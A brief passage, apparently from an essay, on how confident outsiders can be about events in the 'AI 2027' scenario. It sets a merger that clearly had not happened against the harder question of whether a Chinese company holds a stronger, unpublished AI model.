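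The numbers are invented, but the difference they illustrate is real. Outsiders can be fairly confident that the merger in *AI 2027* had not happened by December 2026, but much less confident that no Chinese company has a stronger, unpublished model that a few officials know about, especially if the company keeps publishing good ones.
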